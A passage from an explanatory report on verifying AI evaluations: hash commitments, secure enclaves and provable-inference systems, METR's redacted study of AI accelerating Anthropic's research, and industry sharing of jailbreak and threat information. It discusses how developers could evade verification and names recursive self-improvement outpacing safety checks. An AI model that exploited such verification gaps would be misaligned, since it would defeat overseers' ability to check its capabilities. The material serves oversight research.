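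The blank picture also has to hide the design from an inspector who sees many rounds. Neutron counts vary by chance, and larger counts vary more. A count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17, and one that averages 1,000 by about 32. If the host loaded exactly 700 every time, the totals would vary by only about 17, and the inspector could eventually work out that 300 neutrons were coming through. The host therefore also varies the loads at random, just enough that the totals vary like an ordinary count averaging 1,000.

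The inspector also has to trust the detectors, because hidden electronics could falsify the counts or record too much. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested using detectors that need no electronics and are filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They tested the idea in simulations, and in 2016 Glaser, Goldston and other colleagues demonstrated it with arrangements of metal cubes.

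This protocol only compares objects. If the template is a fake, a match proves that the other object is a fake of the same kind. A match also doesn't prove that either warhead would explode. AI evaluators have a similar difficulty, because they need to know that the model they tested is the one the developer uses or sells.

### Tying a result to secret weights

Models are easier to compare than warheads because weights are digital. A developer can publish a hash of the weights file. An inspector at the data centre can hash the file before a test, and another can do so a year later to check that the developer is still using the same file, without either inspector needing to take a copy.

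A hash commitment is weaker when nobody can inspect the computers running the model, because a company could publish the hash of one model and answer queries with another. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop page from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that outside auditors' results may no longer apply if the running model is a modified version of the one they tested. The hash also covers only the weights, but a model's performance depends on its instructions and tools as well.

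One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Many modern processors and some AI chips have one. It could be used to certify a test in these steps:

1. The chip's maker builds in a secret key for signing statements, and publishes a matching key for checking them.
2. The developer loads its weights, and the chip computes hashes of the weights and of the test program.
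3. The chip runs the test inside the protected area.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the hashes and the score.
5. The recipient checks the signature, and compares the hash of the weights with the one that the developer published.

An enclave could also replace the escrow company. The developer would load encrypted weights, the examiners would load encrypted questions, and only the score would come out.

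Companies already use parts of this method to protect data. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a Google system from November 2025 in which a server must prove that it is running approved software before it receives the credentials it needs. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a similar design, which they called "just a sketch of our research". In that design, a separate service releases decryption keys only if every stage of a computer's start-up matches the expected measurements.

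The recipient has to trust the chip's maker, which could forge a statement if it kept a copy of the signing key. A customer may accept that risk, but a government may not if the chips come from a rival country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules, found that security features built into chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. But these features have unsolved technical problems and severe security weaknesses, including reliance on suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and states might have to replace existing chips that are insecure.

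### Proving the model's computation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a model with secret weights, without anyone having to trust a chip. Google used one to show that its secret quantum circuit passed a set of tests. Researchers call the language-model version provable inference. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that the model with those weights gives a particular answer to a particular prompt.

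The main obstacle is the amount of arithmetic. A large model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and the proof has to account for all of them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reviews the earlier systems. In 2024, zkLLM could prove runs of models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), taking up to 15 minutes per run. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

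Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for any one token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on a single AI chip when it works on a batch of requests, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

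Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main costs:

| | FlashProve |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Chip time, compared with just running the model | About 72 times as much, or 94 times under heavy load |

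Few companies would pay 72 times as much to serve every customer, but a test involves far fewer requests. At these speeds, one chip could prove 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about two and a half hours, and one computer could check the proofs in about five hours. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to omit such proofs from dangerous-capability evaluations that consist of short questions.

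The length limit is more serious. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, or a few pages of text. That is enough for a multiple-choice exam, but not for a simulated network attack in which a model works through dozens of steps and reads the output of each. Solberg's own system, Sable, handles up to 16,384 tokens. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model on a single chip in 92.5 seconds, for about 6 cents. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could work out the weights. It is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

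FlashProve keeps a model's weights secret but not its architecture, the arrangement of its layers. Infobae reports that the time taken to produce a proof might also reveal something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later work.

### What the proofs cover

These proofs describe a slightly different model from the one customers use. Ordinary AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so running a model twice can give different answers. A proof needs arithmetic that always gives the same result, so FlashProve and Sable both convert the model to whole numbers. According to Solberg, FlashProve's converted model ranks a different next token first from the original in 7% to 9% of cases, and Sable's in about 14%. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's conversion lowered scores on standard exams by less than two percentage points, so an exam result would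 probably carry over fairly well to the original model. But a developer that wanted its model to look harmless could choose a conversion that damaged a dangerous ability, and a recipient would need some way to detect this.

Solberg also points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the one token that follows the supplied text, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. An optional setting covers every token of a longer reply, but it checks only that each one meets a looser standard than being the model's first choice. If someone cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a shorter reply. Solberg is describing a competing system, but others can check these points because Anthropic published FlashProve's code.

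*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a way to avoid the conversion by checking that each step of the ordinary calculation falls within an allowed rounding error. In calibration on five models, the checks never rejected honest work. That is reassuring for an honest provider, but a recipient needs to know how often the checks would accept dishonest work, since any allowance for rounding makes some cheating possible.

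The checking software can also be wrong, as Keegan Ryan showed when he forged a proof that Google's program accepted. Anthropic's team took more precautions, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify the mathematics behind FlashProve. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean that can accept only statements covered by their theorem. It agreed with the fast program on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that the team still doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system.

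Recipients who can accept weaker guarantees can use faster methods. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes one that, on a model with 7 billion parameters, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method in the paper's comparison.

A proof of inference also hides the weights but reveals the answer. If a model writes instructions for a nerve agent, the recipient has to read them to check that they are correct. To avoid this, the developer would have to prove a longer computation, in which the model writes an answer and a grading program marks it, and the developer reveals only the mark. For an exam with hashed answers, the grading program would only need to hash the model's answer and compare the hashes. Marking a full set of instructions would probably take another AI model, and the recipient would have to trust that model's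 marking.

### Whether it is the strongest model, and the right test

If all of this worked perfectly, a developer could prove that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on a certain exam. But a regulator would still not know whether the developer had a stronger model it hadn't mentioned.

If a developer warns that one of its models can break into a bank and proves it, the danger is real even if another of its models is better at it. But a reassuring test of one model doesn't show that the others are safe, because the developer could commit to a weak model and test that one. If the company must also prove that its public product uses the weights that outsiders tested, it can't secretly sell a different model, but it could still use a stronger one internally.

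Baker and colleagues accordingly divide the problem into two tasks for states, which are to verify the AI work that others declare and to verify that there is no undeclared work. The second task means accounting for everything that known data centres do and searching for hidden ones. Inspectors could attach devices to AI chips to intercept the data passing between them, or compare a data centre's power use with its declared work. A mismatch would suggest that the chips were also doing something else. These methods need much more research, and until then a determined state could probably get around them. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state trying to hide something.

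Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Training a leading model from scratch might take that much computing power, but fine-tuning one for a dangerous purpose usually takes far less. Even a complete account of the large projects could therefore miss a dangerous fine-tuned version of a declared model.

Nuclear inspectors have a related problem, since verifying 1,000 warheads doesn't prove that a country has no others. But they can watch workers take a warhead apart, which eliminates that warhead. If a developer deletes a model in front of an inspector, there may still be another copy elsewhere.

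The test may also measure the wrong thing. A high score on a chemistry exam shows that a model knows facts about nerve agents, but making one also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. A low score might mean only that the exam left out the step where the model would have helped most. Baker and colleagues make the same point about treaties. States might be able to verify that a model scored below an agreed limit, but someone still has to show that models below the limit are safe, which a cryptographic proof cannot do.

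## Anthropic's faster AI research and the evidence it withheld

A test of one model can't show whether its developer has a stronger one or how quickly the developer is building the next. Someone has to look inside the company to find that out. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gives their conclusions.

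The worry behind the study is a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. AI helps a company build a better model, which then helps more with the next one. If the loop runs fast enough, a model could help build its successor before anyone has checked that the first model is safe.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR was free to publish that conclusion, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

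### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what the team could see. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models over the years, computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys on how much AI helped. METR gives only a summary because Anthropic redacted the detailed description.

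The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to share relevant information even with METR. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well also collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR probably couldn't have finished in 11 weeks without them, but it relied partly on material that the company's own staff had prepared.

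### How METR measured the speed-up

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. At the later rate, scores would rise almost as much in one year as they previously did in two.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, mainly reflects chance variation under one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as chance. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

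METR judged that the overall speed-up was a factor of about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of part of the report, includes several ways METR said it could be wrong. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive than it is. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how fast models' real-world effects were growing.

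Outsiders can't repeat the main calculation because it depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi writes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores rule that out, but readers have to take those scores on trust.

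### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times its old rate. This calculation assumes that the effects of AI and the other causes add together, which they may not.

METR reached its figure partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in its training compute. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the report, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but can't explain why it has lasted.

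Staff using the strongest internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, a much larger gain than the benchmark suggested. Their estimate could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Suppose AI speeds up tasks that used to take 55% of a project's time by a factor of 12, but has no effect on the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The sped-up tasks now take about 5% of the original time, so the whole project takes about half as long.

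Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. The 12-fold figure came from informal polls, and METR had criticized such evidence before. In a May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic redacted most of the remaining reasoning behind the 80%, so readers can't follow it. It also redacted much of the analysis of bottlenecks, which are factors that might stop progress from speeding up further, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but admitted that its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers of the public version probably have less detail than METR had when its view was still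 changing.

### How METR reported around the redactions

Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used these rights in three ways:

1. A redaction summary comes before everything else. It warns readers that they are missing most of the best evidence, and quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".
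2. A table lists important evidence that METR could discuss and important evidence that it could not.
3. Notes in the text mark other gaps at the points where they affect the argument.

METR says that the table and notes together account for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Without them, a reader might assume that METR based its view mainly on the benchmark estimate, which was only the part it could publish. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. When the publishers of the Smyth Report silently deleted a sentence about the Hanford reactors, a Soviet reader noticed and learned where to look. A table of missing evidence openly shows readers where the gaps are, so its descriptions have to be vague enough not to help a competitor.

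A redaction summary is useful only if it changes with the facts. METR's summaries do:

| METR's work | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report noted it |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | The review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
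| Study of Anthropic's acceleration | Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence |

Four companies, including Anthropic, took part in the study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Readers who remember its near-clean statement can tell that the November warning is not a standard disclaimer.

METR's conclusion was less definite than that of the nuclear inspectors who announced in 2003 that the Niger documents were not authentic. The inspectors were judging particular documents, while much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and neither its staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it all together. Most of the METR staff on the project came to think that progress had roughly doubled, but not all of them agreed. Honest and competent people could therefore have reached a different answer from the same evidence. According to Rodriguez,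 METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

There are some reasons to trust that judgement. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is less likely to explain its conclusion. Anthropic also broadly agrees, but its agreement is weaker evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors usually like to hear that a company is getting faster.

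### The public and private versions of the August report

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote in private. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated in the public version of its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of research speed as a warning threshold.

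Anthropic's private version was less reassuring than its public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

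The public wording was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 0.03. If the uncertainty around 1.97 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat, but readers of the public version had no reason to think the chance was anywhere near 46%.

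In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it.

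Anthropic understated its speed when it was about to sell shares and might have been expected to exaggerate. A higher figure would have committed it to stronger precautions. Anthropic may have been trying to avoid that, or it may simply have reported its best guess and left out its doubts. The two versions don't establish which, but they do show the value of letting an evaluator read both. They differed in how Anthropic presented its uncertainty, which no outside test of its models would have revealed.

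METR had worked this way before, on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic gave it drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that was not public. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It judged the published evidence too weak to support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but accepted the conclusion because later tests and public experience with the model supported it.

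### When Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July. Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

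Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development much more closely by the time it reaches that point.

Anthropic warned in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR's report, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

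On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to announce that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than to what it had observed from current ones. Either is enough under the policy, so Anthropic's obligations are the same, but the announcement is harder to check because outsiders can't test models that don't exist yet.

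METR's estimate does not fully settle the matter either, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, which might give a different baseline. Someone with the redacted evidence could probably judge this better.

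### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic and the evaluators were renegotiating their terms while METR was doing the study. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that the talks with Anthropic had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions.

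The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. Two ideas were to have company employees watch the evaluators at work and to stop an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. These measures might well prevent leaks, but staff are less likely to speak frankly with a colleague in the room. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

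Anthropic announced its new terms the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Highest (METR) | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the middle level |

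Six METR employees received company laptops or similar hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level with a review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

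These terms did not cover METR's acceleration study. Anthropic had arranged it earlier in the year and kept the right to redact any non-public information, so the November report is a poor guide to how the new rules work. As written, the new rules are clearly better for readers, but how much better depends on what counts as "narrowly defined", since almost anything that explains faster research could also help a competitor.

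Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Excluding customer data probably does little harm to an assessment like this one. Excluding the architecture could matter more, because an evaluator would want to rule out a better design as an explanation for faster progress. Anthropic also still chooses its own evaluators, so it might not invite back one that displeased it.

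### Whether Anthropic should have published the evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said explaining exactly what drove the speed-up was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

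The argument is serious. A detailed account of which uses of AI had saved the most research time would be valuable to every competitor, and nobody could take it back. The result alone reveals much less. Other developers already expected AI to speed up their research, and OpenAI had publicly set a goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic had also published its own estimates before METR did. So the announcement gave competitors little new evidence that AI could speed up research, and most of what Anthropic still had to protect was in the details.

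The disclosure's weakness is that the redactions serve Anthropic's commercial interests as well as safety. A company that cared only about its lead over competitors would have removed much the same passages and could have given the same explanation. Outsiders can't tell, even from METR's public version, how many of the redactions safety alone would have justified.

Cotra had made the general case for openness six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that it was too early to talk about verifying companies' claims on whether people might lose control of AI, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She said the field lacks evidence, and she wanted evaluators to publish as much of theirs as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgment on hard scientific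 questions.

She expected three benefits. Companies would learn from each other's safety work, which they rarely share in private because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from going faster, could join the discussion. The public could tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones.

Anthropic's reason for redacting conflicts with the first of these. Cotra's examples were methods of training models to behave well and of monitoring them, which are good for competitors to copy. Anthropic wanted to avoid the harm of a competitor copying a way to speed up research. Cotra's case for openness is therefore weaker for evidence about acceleration than for evidence about safety measures.

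Cotra's other two points fully apply here. METR's staff disagreed about evidence that had several plausible readings, which is when outside scientists would be most useful. Readers also can't judge how well METR weighed evidence they can't see. METR conceded that its November report did not achieve the transparency Cotra had described. Cotra accepts that protecting trade secrets makes perfect openness impossible. METR's earlier report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face left out its prompts and code. But she thought careful readers could interpret that report about as well as she could, and nobody could say that of the November one.

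### The request from the House of Commons

Some people have asked for a middle course, in which officials read the full report of about 100 pages in confidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the report, and thezvi supported the suggestion. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for a full, unredacted copy.

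On 4 December, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted passages. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White called METR's findings serious and accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Byrne replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety (Byrne, 2026).

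Byrne has the stronger argument so far. White's reasons explain why Anthropic would not want competitors to read the report, but a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models. The remaining danger is a leak. The foreign flu experts who advised the American biosecurity board in 2012 read paper copies and handed them back, and Anthropic could reduce the risk by offering the committee a similar arrangement.

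Even if the committee's members read the report, they might not be able to tell whether METR was right. METR's and Anthropic's researchers found the evidence hard to interpret, so members would need technical advisers who could read it too. The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise and already works with Anthropic. If its staff read the full report and told the committee whether they agreed with METR, members would have a second opinion without holding a copy.

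## What AI companies tell each other

Anthropic kept METR's full report from the House of Commons committee partly because the withheld passages could speed up other developers. But it has agreed to tell some of those developers about dangers it discovers. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit.

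### What the six companies agreed to share

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that make a model unsafe or insecure | Jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent |
| Threats | Attempts to break into models or tamper with them | Who the attackers may be and how they get in |
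| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, acting without human control |

Sharing is voluntary, so a company's silence says little. Its competitors can't assume that it has found nothing, or that it is hiding something.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information". It mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. Members had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test questions for prompts that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but did not name any.

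Outsiders can't tell how often the companies share information, which of them contribute, or whether any of them has changed a model as a result. Outsiders know least about the sharing of information on capabilities of concern. The February wording implies that members had shared information in all three categories, but every example is about a weakness or a protection. No public document shows that a company has used the agreement to warn the others about a dangerous capability. It is also unclear whether Anthropic used the Forum to tell OpenAI about Mythos Preview before its launch.

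Outsiders also have to take the Forum's account on trust. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum's board consists of one executive from each of the six companies. The Forum could publish a yearly count of messages in each category without revealing their contents.

One use of the agreement became public through the press. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed this, while the other two declined to comment. Cooperation was easy in this case because all three were losing money to the same competitors, so it doesn't show that they would share a warning when doing so was against their own interests.

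Some important developers are not members of the Forum. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts xAI among the five major American developers of advanced models, but xAI is not on the Forum's list. Neither is DeepSeek or any other Chinese company. A warning about a jailbreak may therefore not reach everyone whose models have the same flaw. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so they can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading developers.

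Members also need to agree on what counts as a "serious" problem. In November 2026 the Forum published a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks (Frontier Model Forum, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

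### Three tiers for biological tests

The agreement says what members may share, but not how much detail about a dangerous-capability evaluation should go to whom. For biology, the Forum had already suggested an answer in Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published ten days before it announced the agreement:

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs in it |
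|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, including government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Full accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed methods and results, and how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

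Many items can change tier depending on the result. For example, a report should normally name the model tested, but not if that would direct attackers to a model with an exploitable weakness. A vulnerability can move out of the third tier once the developer has fixed it or after a set time, such as 12 months, as with embargoes in software security.

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they enhanced a model for a test. Many wanted these published, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a model did poorly because it lacks the capability or because the developer didn't try hard enough to elicit it. Others thought this would show criminals how to make the model more capable. The Forum put the details in the second tier and suggested that developers might publish something less specific, such as the number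 of hours they spent on elicitation.

The Forum also reports a view that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and says they may disclose much less when a test shows that it has one. This makes sense because reassurances are harder to prove than warnings, and details of a test that the model failed usually reveal less dangerous information. But under this practice, withholding details can itself suggest that a model has a dangerous ability. If a company published detailed results for five models and only a risk level for the sixth, competitors could guess why, much as Flyorov did when papers on fission stopped appearing. The company loses little if they could already infer the same thing from the published risk level.

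### The limit set by competition law

American law restricts what competitors can agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) explains that courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

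Exchanging information can also cause legal trouble, because companies that know each other's prices and release dates can coordinate without a formal agreement. Felstead thinks most safety cooperation, such as testing each other's models, would probably survive a legal challenge. But companies may still avoid it, because a lawsuit is expensive even for the side that wins.

Some kinds of information are legally safer to share than others. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem under competition law, and a 2015 law exempted it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, concludes that sharing jailbreaks and attack methods is similar, but that discussing capabilities, release timing or the pace of development is legally riskier. The Forum's first two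 categories are therefore fairly safe. The third is riskier because a warning about an unreleased model may reveal how good the model is and suggest when it will come out.

The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers only the three categories and allows recipients to use what they learn for only nine purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that hears about a dangerous capability may check its own models for it, but may not use the warning to plan a product launch. This is hard to enforce, because an executive who learns what a competitor's next model can do will still know it when scheduling a launch.

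The agreement does not commit anyone to slow down. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation stops work on it, and other developers hear about the failure and stop similar work. Its legality depends on how the others come to stop:

| Why the others stop | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | Little |
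| They signed a contract to do so | Considerable; a court might treat it as an illegal restriction of output |
| Each has promised a shared auditor that it will stop when told | Still a concern, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| A law or regulation requires it | None |

This became a live dispute in September 2026. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Dario Amodei asked for a waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at their paying customers' expense. (SpaceXAI is xAI's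 new name.)

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers.

Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One doubted that courts could count safety as a benefit, citing a Supreme Court case about professional engineers. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them by July 2026.

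### A race in which knowledge adds danger

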